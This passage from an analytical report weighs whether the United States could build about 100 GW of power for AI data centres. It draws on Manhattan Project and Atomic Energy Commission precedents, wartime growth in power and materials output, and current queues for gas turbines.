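Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for useful robots soars at the end of 2027. They estimate what factories could be making three years later, based partly on how much past emergencies such as the Second World War sped up production. Between 1.5 and 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible. More than 15 million would need unusual luck. Ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These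 figures assume that humans do all the work. Robots that helped to build more robots would speed up production, but only after the first few waves.

### Starting a mobilisation before the robots exist

A programme that began now would end in late 2031. On Denain and Rivière's timetable, which already assumes a breakthrough by the end of 2027, useful robots would arrive in large numbers only in the programme's final year. If 150,000 robots, a tenth of the lower figure, went to American power and data-centre projects, and each replaced four workers, as Binder assumes, they would still do the work of 600,000 people. But the programme would have had to order its turbines and transformers years before the robots arrived, and to build most of its sites with human crews.

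A government could prepare for robots without relying on them. It could pay for more reducer factories and arrange in advance which car plants to convert, at little cost compared with the $360 billion of power plants in the test case. Training fewer electricians on the assumption that robots will replace them would be reckless. Some new electricians may face competition from robots within a few years of qualifying if Cotra is right, but the country will need them for decades if Lee is right.

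Waiting for automation would also be risky because automation may itself need the power. Binder estimates that an eight-chip server could do the thinking for about 130 workers and would draw about 12 kW. Replacing all of the roughly 160 million American workers would then take:

160 million ÷ 130 × 12 kW ≈ 15 GW

Automating the country's workforce would take about 15 GW if Binder's figure for the computing needed to match a human brain is right. That is half of what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. But nobody knows the true figure, and the estimate he uses has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If the true figure is ten times his, the country would need about 150 GW, one and a half times the test case.

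The arrival of capable robots could slow a power programme at first. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods in the early years and drawing more people into factory work. Power projects would then compete for machine tools and building crews with the robot factories meant to relieve the shortage.

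## How the Manhattan Project got its electricity and materials

Officials who want a national effort for AI most often compare it to the Manhattan Project. The Army built a power station at Oak Ridge for the project and paid for new power lines and substations. But the project also relied heavily on existing supplies, including silver from government vaults and barrels of uranium ore from a New York warehouse.

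### The one-seventh claim

Oak Ridge used most of its electricity to enrich uranium, raising the proportion of uranium-235, the lighter kind that can explode in a bomb. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, wrote in his 1987 autobiography that the site consumed one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. A Department of Energy booklet repeats the figure, as does a sign described in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

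If Nichols were right, Oak Ridge would be an almost exact precedent for the 100 GW test case, which would use about a sixth of the electricity the country generates now, or about a seventh of the total once the new plants were running.

He was wrong by a factor of about sixteen. The physicist Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked the claim against official records. According to Vincent Jones's Army history of the project, Oak Ridge's consumption peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kWh. The whole country generated an average of 272.8 billion kWh a year from 1943 to 1945, or about 22.7 billion a month:

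200 million ÷ 22,700 million ≈ 0.9%

Reed suspects that Nichols was remembering the site's share of a much smaller system, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that runs dams and power plants in the region. TVA's capacity grew from 1,493 MW in November 1942 to 2,507 MW in August 1945. By then Oak Ridge could draw up to 310 MW:

310 ÷ 2,507 ≈ 12%

That is about one-eighth, which is close enough to one-seventh to make this a plausible guess.

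The Manhattan District's own postwar history puts Oak Ridge's electricity use in August 1945 at 300 million kWh, which would raise the site's share to 1.3%. But that would mean an average load of about 400 MW, well above the 310 MW that Jones gives as the site's limit. Jones's figure of 200 million kWh implies an average of 269 MW, which is within that limit.

The Manhattan Project's largest factory complex used slightly less power than xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, can probably now draw from the grid. The test case would use about 300 times as much.

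### Where the electricity came from

The Army's planners first expected to need 100 to 150 MW. They considered sites in Tennessee, Illinois, California and Washington state, and according to the Manhattan District, the need for plentiful, continuous power was the main reason they chose the Tennessee Valley. Their estimate was far too low, and the site ended up with more than twice as much power.

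TVA already had a high-voltage line between two of its dams, Norris and Watts Bar, that passed within a few miles of the site. Crews cut the line and ran two short lines from the cut ends to a new substation. They started on 7 February 1943 and finished on 15 June, and TVA charged a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. In December 1943, when the Army expanded one of its enrichment plants, engineers proposed another line from Fort Loudoun Dam, 14 miles away. This line ran on wooden poles, and TVA had it working by July 1944.

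New American power lines now take more than ten years on average, but many are much longer than 14 miles. The Army also had another federal agency to acquire the land, design the lines and build them.

The site's own power station was a bigger job. Builders broke ground on 1 June 1943 and had the first turbine in service by 15 April 1944, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area*. That took ten and a half months, less than a third of today's wait for a new gas turbine. The finished station burned coal and had 14 generators totalling 238 MW. They averaged 17 MW each, slightly smaller than the turbines xAI uses at Southaven.

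The Army built the power station partly because TVA was short of power and partly because K-25, the plant it served, might need current at unusual frequencies. In K-25, compressors pushed uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The compressors' speed depended on the frequency of the current, and work on the buildings started before the engineers knew what speed they needed. American grids run at 60 cycles a second, so the engineers built a station that could vary the frequency between 45 and 65 and also supply 120. In the end, all but one section of K-25 ran at 60, and the Army could then sell spare electricity back to TVA at the cost of generating it.

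The station soon had little electricity to spare. In 1944 the Army added another enrichment plant that ran on steam from the same boilers, which left less for generating electricity. To make up the difference, TVA had to build one more power line from Fort Loudoun between August and December.

TVA probably supplied most of Oak Ridge's power overall. Its bills made up $14.1 million (77%) of the site's $18.3 million electricity cost from October 1943 to the end of 1946.

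TVA's capacity grew by 1,014 MW between November 1942 and August 1945. Even if Oak Ridge had drawn its full 310 MW from TVA, about 700 MW of that growth would have been left for other customers, so they didn't have to give up power they already had. They may still have received less than they would have without the project, depending on how much TVA would have expanded anyway.

The project arranged to take power from other customers in an emergency. Its plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, depended on the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal supplier, and even a short interruption could have been disastrous. In September 1944 the War Production Board directed Bonneville to supply Hanford before any other customer if power ran short, whatever its contracts required. Bonneville never had to do so, according to the priorities volume of the Manhattan District's history (1947).

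Much of the demand disappeared when the war ended. In mid-1945, TVA and the Army were preparing for another 145 MW of load at Oak Ridge by February 1946. TVA expected to spend about $2 million on its own system, of which the project would cover roughly $600,000. After Japan surrendered, they dropped most of this work. In 1946, TVA built one of the cancelled lines at its own expense because its other customers needed more power.

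### Silver from the Treasury

Copper was harder to find than electricity. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium with huge electromagnets, and the copper for their coils would have been taken from other war programmes, particularly artillery shells. Silver conducts electricity at least as well as copper, and the Treasury had a large stock. The Manhattan District first estimated that it needed 6,000 tons of silver, but it then enlarged the plant and borrowed about 14,700 tons from the Treasury.

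Between October 1942 and September 1944, contractors melted the Treasury's silver bars and cast them into coils and heavy conductors (Reed, *Bullion to B-fields*). About half of the first-stage separation buildings and two of the second-stage buildings had silver windings, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Ivory (soap) Flakes and historic artifacts*. The Treasury got its silver back after many years, according to Inside Science.

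Using silver that had been lying in vaults added to the country's supply of conductors and freed copper for shells. It was also lucky that the government owned so much silver, which it had bought under a programme that Time's *Mining Silver in Uniform* called "the greatest boondoggle the world has ever seen". Time expected the Treasury to lend more than 40,000 tons to war plants, including at least 14,000 tons to the Aluminum Company of America. Oak Ridge's loan was therefore part of a wider policy, although the District's history describes other plants' loans as very small.

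A mobilisation for AI would need a similar stock of idle metal to repeat this. OpenAI's proposed reserve of copper and aluminium might eventually provide one, but not at the start.

### Uranium that somebody had already mined

The project had even better luck with uranium. The richest source was Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Belgian Congo that its owner, Union Minière, had worked mainly for radium. Demand for radium fell in the 1930s, and the mine flooded and closed, but large stocks of ore remained above ground.

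Edgar Sengier, the company's director, had heard from British scientists that the ore could be dangerous in German hands. In 1940 he shipped about 1,200 tons of it, half of the mine's stocks, to a warehouse on Staten Island, but then had trouble finding a buyer. After Pearl Harbor, a State Department official approached him about cobalt and ignored his suggestion that the government should be more interested in uranium. Nichols learned of the ore only in autumn 1942, when Sengier applied for a licence to send some to Canada, and he quickly arranged to buy it along with stocks still in Africa.

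Union Minière eventually supplied about two-thirds of the project's uranium, according to the National Park Service's *Staten Island, New York*. Its ore contained much more uranium per ton than American or Canadian ore. The project used those sources too, but it could start without waiting for a new mine. There is no similar unused stockpile of copper large enough for 100 GW of power plants.

### What the top priority rating did

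In July 1942 the project's ordinary priority rating was AA-3, the same as other war construction, partly because a higher rating would have attracted attention. It rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944, but only when other construction projects' ratings rose too, so the higher ratings alone hardly improved its place in the queue.

From 26 September 1942, the Manhattan Project could give an AAA rating, the highest in the priority system, to any item it couldn't otherwise get in time. This was its main advantage, as no other organisation had such freedom to use the rating. Early in 1943 the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, where 80% of orders already carried an AA-1 rating. The project's order was rated AA-3 and would have waited behind nearly all of them, so the Manhattan District raised it to AAA.

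By March 1946 the Manhattan District had issued more than $77 million of AAA ratings. In the five months from October 1944, it accounted for 41% of all AAA ratings by value, compared with 23% for the rest of the Army and 36% for everyone else, including the Navy.

The top priority rating, AAA, put the project ahead of other buyers, but it stopped working when too many orders had it. By spring 1944, the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago had more than 100 AAA orders from the project alone, mostly for transformers and similar parts. Officers from different branches each told the company that theirs was the most important job of the war. The District had to send people to decide which of the project's orders came first, and then planned almost the whole factory's production for about a year.

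Allis-Chalmers, which was making blowers for K-25 at a government-owned plant in Wisconsin, was short of workers and badly behind on production. The War Production Board set the delivery schedule and the District issued AAA ratings for $2.5 million of blowers in April 1944, but by July it was clear that the company would still miss its dates. In August the Board ordered it to move about 300 machinists from its main factory to the blower plant, which left less labour for its other customers.

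Officers also spent a lot of time looking for unused equipment and materials. Early in 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The District learned that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at the Brewster factory on Long Island. It stationed an officer there to stop other agencies from removing the tools, and obtained all 70. Over the whole project, it acquired about 4,000 used machine tools and 5,000 new ones. It once bought 80,000 pounds of stainless steel two, three or four pieces at a time from warehouses around the country.

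The District wrote this account itself and emphasised how hard it had tried not to disrupt other programmes, but it admitted that the War Production Board and the Army's own production staff constantly complained about disruption. The District's methods suited a buyer with thousands of urgent but mostly modest orders. They would help a programme that needed a large share of the country's transformers much less, because most of the orders ahead of it in the queue would soon be its own.

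### The power plants of the 1950s

The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan District in 1947, is a closer precedent for AI than the wartime project. It needed far more electricity than Oak Ridge had used during the war, and existing power systems couldn't supply enough.

In 1953, American nuclear weapons facilities already used at least 2.5% of national electricity, according to *American Heritage*. The Atomic Energy Commission was building enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. Barton's *Atomic Energy and the Ohio River* reports that the Commission estimated these plants and Oak Ridge would need 47.2 TWh a year at full capacity. That is an average of 5.4 GW, twenty times Oak Ridge's wartime peak, and more electricity than France generated in 1950.

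In 1942 the Army looked for a site with plenty of power. For Paducah, the Commission wanted a site with enough fuel and water for large new power plants, and enough existing power to use while they were being built. To save time, it considered only land that the government already owned at least in part. The Department of Energy has now similarly offered federal sites for data centres.

The Portsmouth enrichment plant is the clearest example of how fast new supply could arrive. The president signed the law funding it on 15 July 1952. A group of private utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) on 1 October to power the plant, and builders broke ground on it on 18 November. OVEC built two coal plants on the Ohio River, Kyger Creek (about 1.1 GW) and Clifty Creek (1.3 GW). Kyger Creek and five of Clifty Creek's six units started in 1955, and the last unit followed in 1956.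 They were the largest power plants that private industry had built at the time.

Going from a new company to more than 2 GW of running plant therefore took little more than three years. The power plants also needed new 330,000-volt transmission lines, which equalled the American voltage record, and the largest oil-filled circuit breakers ever used in the country, according to the Department of Energy's *Historic American Engineering Record for Selected Processing and Support Facilities* (2022).

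OVEC planned to spend about $371 million on the two plants and their lines, or $155 per kilowatt. Coal companies and barge operators expected to spend another $44 million on mines and transport. Consumer prices have risen about twelvefold since then, so OVEC's $155 per kilowatt would be roughly $1,900 today, a little over half of the $3,600 for the gas plants now planned at Portsmouth. OVEC's figure is lower partly because its coal plants had few of the pollution controls that a new one would need today.

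The government bought the power but didn't own the plants. The utilities jointly owned OVEC, which sold power to the Commission, and later to the Department of Energy, under an agreement that lasted until 2003. For Paducah, a private company called Electric Energy built a plant at Joppa, Illinois, to supply three-eighths of the power. The plant cost about $197 million, including power lines. TVA supplied the rest from its new Shawnee plant, and also supplied Oak Ridge.

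By 1957 the Commission used 6.7% of the country's electricity, according to Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun*, as excerpted in the reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*. Its building programme had needed more than 11% of the nickel and 34% of the stainless steel that the country produced in a year. Portsmouth alone employed up to 22,500 construction workers, including 1,200 welders at the peak of the pipework.

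### From 5 GW to 100

These loads are easiest to compare as shares of the electricity that the country generated at the time:

| Load | Average power | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, August 1945 | 0.27 GW | 0.9% |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1957 | About 5 GW | 6.7% |
| Berg and Ho's cluster, with the power figure corrected | 13–15 GW | About 3% |
| 100 GW test case | 80 GW | About 14% |

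The 5 GW figure is based on the Commission's estimate for its three enrichment plants, and the other shares assume that the AI loads run all year.

Berg and Ho's cluster would need about three times Oak Ridge's share of national electricity but less than half the Commission's. A government could probably supply that much power given as much time as the Commission had. But Berg and Ho's plan allowed much less time, and Oak Ridge's methods would be hard to scale up to three times the share.

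The test case goes well beyond both precedents. The Commission's share rose by about four percentage points in four years, while the test case would have to add 14 points in five, nearly three times the pace. It would require the equivalent of more than forty OVECs at once. The Commission and its suppliers built one, plus Joppa and TVA's plants, and even that programme took a third of a year's stainless steel.

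OVEC shows that a government can get several gigawatts built quickly without running the construction itself, if it gives utilities a customer they can rely on. But within ten years, well before the plants wore out, the Commission had produced more enriched uranium than its weapons required. Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek could keep selling power because they were on the grid and belonged to utilities with millions of other customers. Kyger Creek still generated more than 5 TWh in 2022. A gas plant that serves only one data centre, with no grid connection, would have nowhere else to sell its electricity if the AI company left.

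## How fast power and materials output grew in past mobilisations

The Atomic Energy Commission was a single large customer. During the Second World War, most of American industry wanted more electricity and metal at the same time, and official statistics record how much it got. All the columns except the first are in thousands of tonnes:

| Year | Utilities' output (1939 = 100) | Aluminium smelted | Synthetic rubber made | Copper mined | Copper imported |
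|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100 | 149 | – | 660 | 320 |
| 1940 | 109 | 187 | – | 797 | 508 |
| 1941 | 123 | 280 | 9 | 869 | 982 |
| 1942 | 139 | 473 | 23 | 980 | 1,046 |
| 1943 | 153 | 835 | 235 | 990 | 1,016 |
| 1944 | 163 | 704 | 765 | 883 | 1,159 |
| 1945 | 167 | 449 | – | 701 | 1,254 |

The first column is from Carter's *Index of industrial production-all utilities* and includes gas as well as electricity. The copper figures are from USGS's *U.S. Statistics for copper*. The rubber figures are from the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) and cover only 1941 to 1944.

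Aluminium output grew more than fivefold in four years, and synthetic rubber output grew 90-fold in three. Copper mine output grew by half, but most of that increase came before Pearl Harbor. Even in 1943, the mines produced only 9% more than in 1929.

### Where the extra electricity came from

US electricity demand rose 68% between 1939 and 1945, according to CSIS. *Electrical Power* reports that total generation rose from 161.3 TWh in 1939 to 279.5 TWh in 1944. That increase equals 13.5 GW of continuous output, about a sixth of what the 100 GW test case would use on average. But the country was much smaller then, and relative to existing supply, the wartime increase was more than four times as large as the one the test case would require.

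Mobilisation may not have made power output grow much faster. *1939 a Record Breaking Year in Electricity* reports that output rose 12% in 1939, although part of that was recovery from the 1938 recession. On Carter's index, utility output grew by about 10% a year from 1939 to 1944 and by almost 9% a year from 1945 to 1950, without central direction.

Most of the wartime increase probably came from using power plants harder. Utilities had about 40 GW of capacity in autumn 1939 and generated about 130 TWh that year, so they used this fraction of what their plants could have produced:

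130 TWh ÷ (40 GW × 8,760 hours) ≈ 37%

Utilities planned to add 3.1 GW in 1941 but managed only about 2.5 GW, because materials and workers were short and turbine makers were busy with other orders. Capacity therefore grew by about 6% that year, while the electricity that utilities delivered grew by 18%.

Suppose that utilities added 2.5 GW in each of the five years to the end of 1944. This is probably generous, since the War Production Board reported that the expansion was largely complete by 1943. Utilities generated 231 TWh in 1944, so the fraction would have been:

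231 TWh ÷ (52.5 GW × 8,760 hours) ≈ 50%

If the new plants had run for only as much of the year as plants did in 1939, they would have supplied about 40 of the extra 100 TWh. The other 60 TWh came from running all plants, old and new, for more of the year.

Factories helped by working at night and through the summer, when demand used to dip. The government also kept the clocks an hour ahead all year. In 1944 the Board estimated that going back to standard time would probably require another 1 GW of power plants.

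Because the plants ran this hard with no quiet season, utilities put off maintenance. In 1944 the Board had to authorise more capacity so that utilities could take overworked equipment out of service for repair. Private utilities were still short of generators several years after the war, when Time reported that they hoped to rebuild a safe reserve of 15% by 1950. California had to ration electricity in 1948.

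### Power pools and the choice of sites

In the First World War, factories ran short of power within months. *Powering the Fight* (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, 2026) describes how chemical and steel plants around Niagara Falls and Buffalo, which made chlorine, abrasives and alloys for shells and rifles, could have used another 15 MW and had to produce less without it. The War Department later concluded that the country had more than enough generating capacity but lacked the lines to carry power to the factories. In August 1918 the government asked Congress for authority to build an interconnected system, but the war ended before Congress passed the bill.

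President Roosevelt started planning earlier for the next mobilisation. In 1938 he had the Federal Power Commission, which regulated interstate transmission, survey the country's power supply with the War Department. They expected a war to need about 5 GW more, on top of 1.1 GW for ordinary growth, and warned of "widespread and critical shortages". The utilities disagreed, and in June 1940 Charles Kellogg, the president of their trade association, said that power supply need not limit munitions production.

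Kellogg was roughly right about the national total, and the government was right that the power was often not where it was needed. Emanuel and colleagues think events proved Kellogg wrong, and cite his own December 1941 report that capacity had fallen 600 MW short. That shortfall was the gap between the capacity utilities had planned to add that year and what they added. They still had more than 9 GW in reserve.

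The US government wanted to make aluminium in Arkansas, which would take 120 MW, but the state had only 100 MW of capacity. Days after the United States entered the war, 11 utilities in the region agreed to share their power. They estimated that new lines between their systems would free another 200 MW from existing plants. Neighbouring utilities rarely reach peak demand at the same time, so each can lend its spare capacity to the others. In 1942 a similar pool in the Northwest joined 150 public and private plants with a combined capacity of 3.3 GW, and that May the War Production Board ordered every utility to exchange power. In the Pacific Southwest, running all the utilities as one system allowed them to postpone 715 MW of new plants, more than twice Oak Ridge's maximum load.

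The government also tried to match the sites of power plants and war factories. Roosevelt instructed officials to work out how much power defence orders would require and check that the supply was adequate. In Tennessee, the TVA built two dams largely to supply aluminium production. It finished Cherokee Dam in 16 months, a year ahead of schedule, and Douglas Dam in just over 12 months. When the work peaked in early 1942, the TVA was designing or building 12 hydroelectric projects and a steam plant, with 28,000 people working on them, according to TVA's *The 1940s*.

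These measures mostly worked. Voltage drops and fuel shortages sometimes disrupted factories and smelters, but managers coped by staggering shifts. In 1944 the Board reported no important shortage of electricity, but meters, small transformers and poles were so scarce that it had to ration new connections.

### Aluminium, magnesium and rubber

Roosevelt called for an air force of 50,000 planes in May 1940, and planes needed aluminium. Smelters make aluminium by passing a large current through alumina, and at the time this took about 20,000 kWh a ton. At that rate, smelters would have needed about 18 TWh a year at the 1943 peak, or an average of 2.1 GW, nearly eight times Oak Ridge's load in August 1945.

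More than half of the increase since 1939 came in 1943, because the new smelters and their power supply took years to build. By then the country was producing more aluminium than it needed. Aircraft makers cut their orders, and the Board closed about half of the country's smelting capacity during 1944, which freed electricity for other users. Then the German offensive that December raised aircraft orders again. There was plenty of raw aluminium, but the mills that rolled it into sheet had let workers go and couldn't quickly replace them.

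Magnesium production also grew rapidly before demand fell. In the week after Pearl Harbor, officials set a target of 49 million pounds of magnesium a month for incendiary bombs, which the Board later called "fantastically high". Industry had built that much capacity by 1944, and output that year was nearly 50 times the 1939 level. But demand was already falling, and the Board planned to cut production from a peak of 42 million pounds a month to 7.5 million in 1945.

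Rubber was more urgent, because Japan had captured the source of 90% of America's natural rubber. The government and industry replaced it with synthetic rubber, but took until 1944 to produce it in bulk. Until then, the country drew on a stockpile, which fell from 633,000 long tons in 1942 to 140,000 at the start of 1944.

The new rubber plants caused shortages elsewhere. They needed petroleum that refiners also needed for aviation fuel, so some plants switched to alcohol made from grain. They also competed with aviation fuel producers for benzene. The largest tyres still needed natural rubber, so the natural rubber stockpile kept shrinking even after synthetic output had risen sharply.

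### Why copper mining grew so little

From 1942 the government paid mines extra for copper, lead and zinc, to make it worth digging poor ore that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. Each mine received the controlled price for output up to its quota and a premium for anything above it. The controlled price for copper was 11.4 cents a pound throughout the war. There were 3,412 mines with quotas by the end of 1944, and premiums for the three metals cost nearly $82 million that year, up from $64 million in 1943.

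Copper output fell by 11% in 1944 anyway. Mining paid less than other war work, and the armed forces drafted many miners. Employment in metal mining fell by 22% during the year. Those who stayed worked an average of 44.8 hours a week instead of 43.9, far too small an increase to make up for the loss. The Board acknowledged that the premiums were now maintaining output instead of increasing it.

The United States got most of its extra copper from abroad. It had net exports of 81,000 tonnes in 1939 but net imports of 720,000 tonnes in 1943. Production in the rest of the world rose by only about 130,000 tonnes over those four years, so most of the imports must have been copper that other countries would otherwise have bought. Scrap, including fired cartridge cases from the battlefields, made up about 45% of the supply in 1944.

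Factories can generally expand more easily than mines. A company can build another smelter or rubber plant wherever it can get power and raw materials. A copper mine has to be where the ore is, and a mine that digs poorer ore needs more workers and machines for each tonne of metal. But growth rates exaggerate the difference. Magnesium grew faster in percentage terms because the industry started from almost nothing, yet its annual output rose by only about 150,000 tonnes, less than half of what the copper mines added between 1939 and 1943.

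### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The Controlled Materials Plan covered only three metals because nearly all weapons and machines contained steel, copper or aluminium. The Board left most other decisions to the agencies that used the metals. Each quarter, a committee estimated how much metal the mills would produce and divided it among 13 agencies, such as the Navy and the office responsible for electric utilities. Each agency split its share among its main contractors, who passed some on to their suppliers.

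Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mills can make 1,000 tonnes of copper wire and the agencies want 1,400. If every order has a high priority rating, the mills receive orders for 1,400 tonnes, and whoever ordered last goes without. Under the plan, the committee gives the Navy 400 tonnes, the Army 500 and the other agencies 100 between them. The Navy must decide which ships to postpone before any shipyard starts building them. In practice the committee allotted slightly more metal than was available, because some contractors always failed to use their share.

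The armed forces received about 78% of the aluminium and 55% of the ordinary steel in 1944. Electric utilities' needs were modest by then, and their office received about 1% of the steel and 9% of the copper wire. Consumer spending on durable goods, adjusted for inflation, fell by 62% between 1941 and 1944.

The plan worked smoothly in its first full year, by the Board's own account, but it couldn't prevent shortages of materials it didn't cover. Manufacturers had replaced scarce metals with lead and timber, which then became scarce too. Government lead stocks fell from 265,000 tons in April 1943 to 90,000 at the end of 1944, about a month's supply. Orders for iron castings, which were also outside the plan, piled up at the foundries. A modern plan that controlled only copper and transformers might still run short of circuit breakers or switchgear.

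According to Gropman, the government set up its first agency to study mobilisation in August 1939 and the last of its supervising agencies in May 1943. Building the whole system of controls therefore took almost four years, which is most of the time allowed for the test case.

### Growth before and after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière compared how fast production of six goods was growing before and after a sudden rise in demand. A figure of 2 means that output doubled each year. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

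| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | About 4.7 |
| First-person-view (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | About 1.7 |

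They conclude that shocks sped up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". That range leaves out the highest case, synthetic rubber, and the lowest, FPV drones, which pilots steer by video. Rubber is easy to set aside because it was a new industry with almost no earlier output. The drone figure is harder to interpret. Output that grows by a factor of 1.32 a year takes two and a half years to double, which doesn't fit their description of makers going from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. The figure may cover a wider market than the one that grew so fast.

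The list contains only manufactured goods. By the same measure, growth in electricity output hardly accelerated, and growth in copper mining slowed from about 25% a year between 1933 and 1939, as the mines recovered from the Depression, to 11% a year between 1939 and 1943. The range of 1.4 to 2.2 might be a fair guide for turbines or transformers, but not for the copper used in them.

Artillery shells are probably the best recent guide to how fast rich countries can expand output of a product they need urgently without putting their economies on a war footing. Growth of 70% a year is impressive for a stagnant industry, but far slower than in the 1940s. War Production Board figures show that output of shells for the main American field howitzer rose from 353,000 in 1941 to 37.6 million in 1944, multiplying by an average of 4.7 each year. Much of that reflects the tiny starting point, but output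 still grew 2.5-fold in 1944.

### Which conditions of 1940 still hold

The country's 1,251 GW of power plants produce about 38% of what they could if they ran at full power all year, which leaves as large a share of capacity idle as in 1939. Not all of it can be used, because many of the plants are wind and solar farms, which can't raise their output on demand. Coal and gas plants can generate more outside peak hours, and flexible data centres could use that spare output much as night shifts did in the war.

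Utilities now routinely share power with their neighbours, so they have already made the easiest gains from pooling. There is more to gain from sharing between regions. Emanuel and colleagues report that lines between regions can carry only about 85 GW, and that the organisation responsible for grid reliability has recommended adding at least 35 GW. All three work for a consultancy that promotes transmission for defence, but the wartime record supports them on this point. However, the remaining gains need long new lines, while some of the wartime gains needed only short links or an agreement to cooperate.

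Unemployed workers would help much less now, because electricians and line workers take years to train. Even the war economy used up its reserve of workers. By 1944 only 840,000 Americans were unemployed, and the labour force, including the armed forces, had grown by more than 8 million since 1941. The most urgent programmes delayed by labour shortages still lacked 150,000 to 250,000 workers each month.

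The United States has lost most of its domestic aluminium supply chain. In 1943 it smelted more than 40% of the world's aluminium, and its imports equalled about 14% of consumption. In 2020, net imports equalled about 53% of consumption (Bray, *Aluminum*, 2024). White & Case's *The US has lost virtually all of its primary aluminum production* (2025) charts the decline since 1943, and CSIS counts only four remaining smelters. The country could build new smelters, but they would compete with data centres for electricity.

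Wartime aluminium, magnesium and rubber came mostly from new plants, so converting factories matters less for power and materials than the stories of car plants making tanks suggest. The government took much of the financial risk of building. In 1942 federal money paid for $14 billion of the $21.8 billion spent on expanding the country's industrial facilities. When demand for aluminium and magnesium fell, the Board cut production at government-owned plants first, so that private companies weren't left with idle ones. A government could take on similar risk today for makers of transformers and turbines, who have good reason to hesitate to build factories for a boom that may end before the factories pay for themselves.

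## How fast power plants and grid equipment can be added today

Egypt provides the best recent example of a crash programme for power plants. After several summers of blackouts, its government ordered three gas plants from Siemens in June 2015, and all three were running by July 2018. Each has eight gas turbines and four steam turbines, with a total capacity of 4.8 GW. Siemens and two Egyptian contractors, Orascom and Elsewedy, built the same design at every site. The plants cost about €6 billion, or less than $500 per kilowatt, under a seventh of the price at Portsmouth.

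Egypt shows how fast builders can work, as Berg and Ho say, but Siemens had turbines to sell then. World demand for gas-fired capacity averaged about 30 GW a year in the decade before COVID-19 and is now above 100 GW, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). A government placing the same order today would join a long queue.

Egypt also ended up with far more generating capacity than it needed. It then ran short of gas, so modern plants stood idle and rolling blackouts returned in 2023 and 2024.

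### The test case in gas turbines

The 100 GW test case is about seven Egyptian programmes at once. Firm supply also needs spare plants, because turbines stop for maintenance and sometimes break down. With a 15% reserve, the total is 115 GW. In Egypt, each gas turbine and its share of the steam turbines supplied 600 MW, of which about 400 MW came from the gas turbine itself. At that size:

115 GW ÷ 0.6 GW ≈ 190 large gas turbines

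190 × 0.4 GW = 76 GW of gas turbines, not counting the steam turbines

The factories of the world can make 60 to 70 GW of gas turbines a year, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. Only about four years of deliveries would help, since a turbine that arrives in the fifth year leaves too little time to finish the plant around it:

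76 GW ÷ (4 × 65 GW) ≈ 29%

The test case would therefore take more than a quarter of the world's gas turbine production for American data centres alone. The largest turbines would be even scarcer. GE Vernova, the biggest maker, took orders for 15 turbines of its largest class in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery International's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). At that pace, 190 turbines would equal more than three years of its orders.

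Fuel is less of a problem. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, use an efficiency of 45.2% for combined-cycle plants, based on federal data. A cubic foot of gas contains about 0.304 kWh of heat, so:

700 billion kWh of electricity ÷ 0.452 ≈ 1,550 billion kWh of heat a year

1,550 billion kWh ÷ 0.304 ≈ 5.1 trillion cubic feet a year, or 14 billion a day

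Enki AI reports that the US Energy Information Administration expects the country to produce 120.8 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day in 2026. The test case would burn about 12% of that, or about 9% with the best new plants, which are closer to 60% efficient. This would require a lot of extra drilling and pipeline, but US gas output has previously grown by more than this in five years.

Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid estimate that gas power has the warming effect of 885 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour over a century, including leaks. At that rate, the test case would emit about 280 million tonnes a year, roughly a fifth of what American power plants emit now.

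### Why a turbine takes years to arrive

Most of the wait for a new gas turbine is time spent in the manufacturer's queue. GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract in mid-2026 and expected to be producing 20 GW a year by the autumn, so it had almost six years of work at that rate. Only 53 GW was firm orders, and the other 63 GW was reservations, which customers make to hold a place in the factory's schedule. Some of those customers may drop out.

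Quoted waits for turbines vary by manufacturer and turbine size. Newkirk and colleagues give four to seven years for new turbines, and Mitsubishi was signing contracts in June for delivery between 2031 and 2034. Siemens Energy quotes about three years (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). Its 69 GW backlog would take more than four years to fill at the current rate of output, so presumably many of its customers want their turbines later than the earliest date on offer.

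The queue keeps growing because orders exceed what factories can make. Buyers worldwide ordered more than 100 GW in 2025, and American buyers appear to account for about half of that. They ordered 51 GW in 2025 and another 18 GW in the first three months of 2026, according to S&P Global. At that rate, American buyers alone would soon take the world's entire output.

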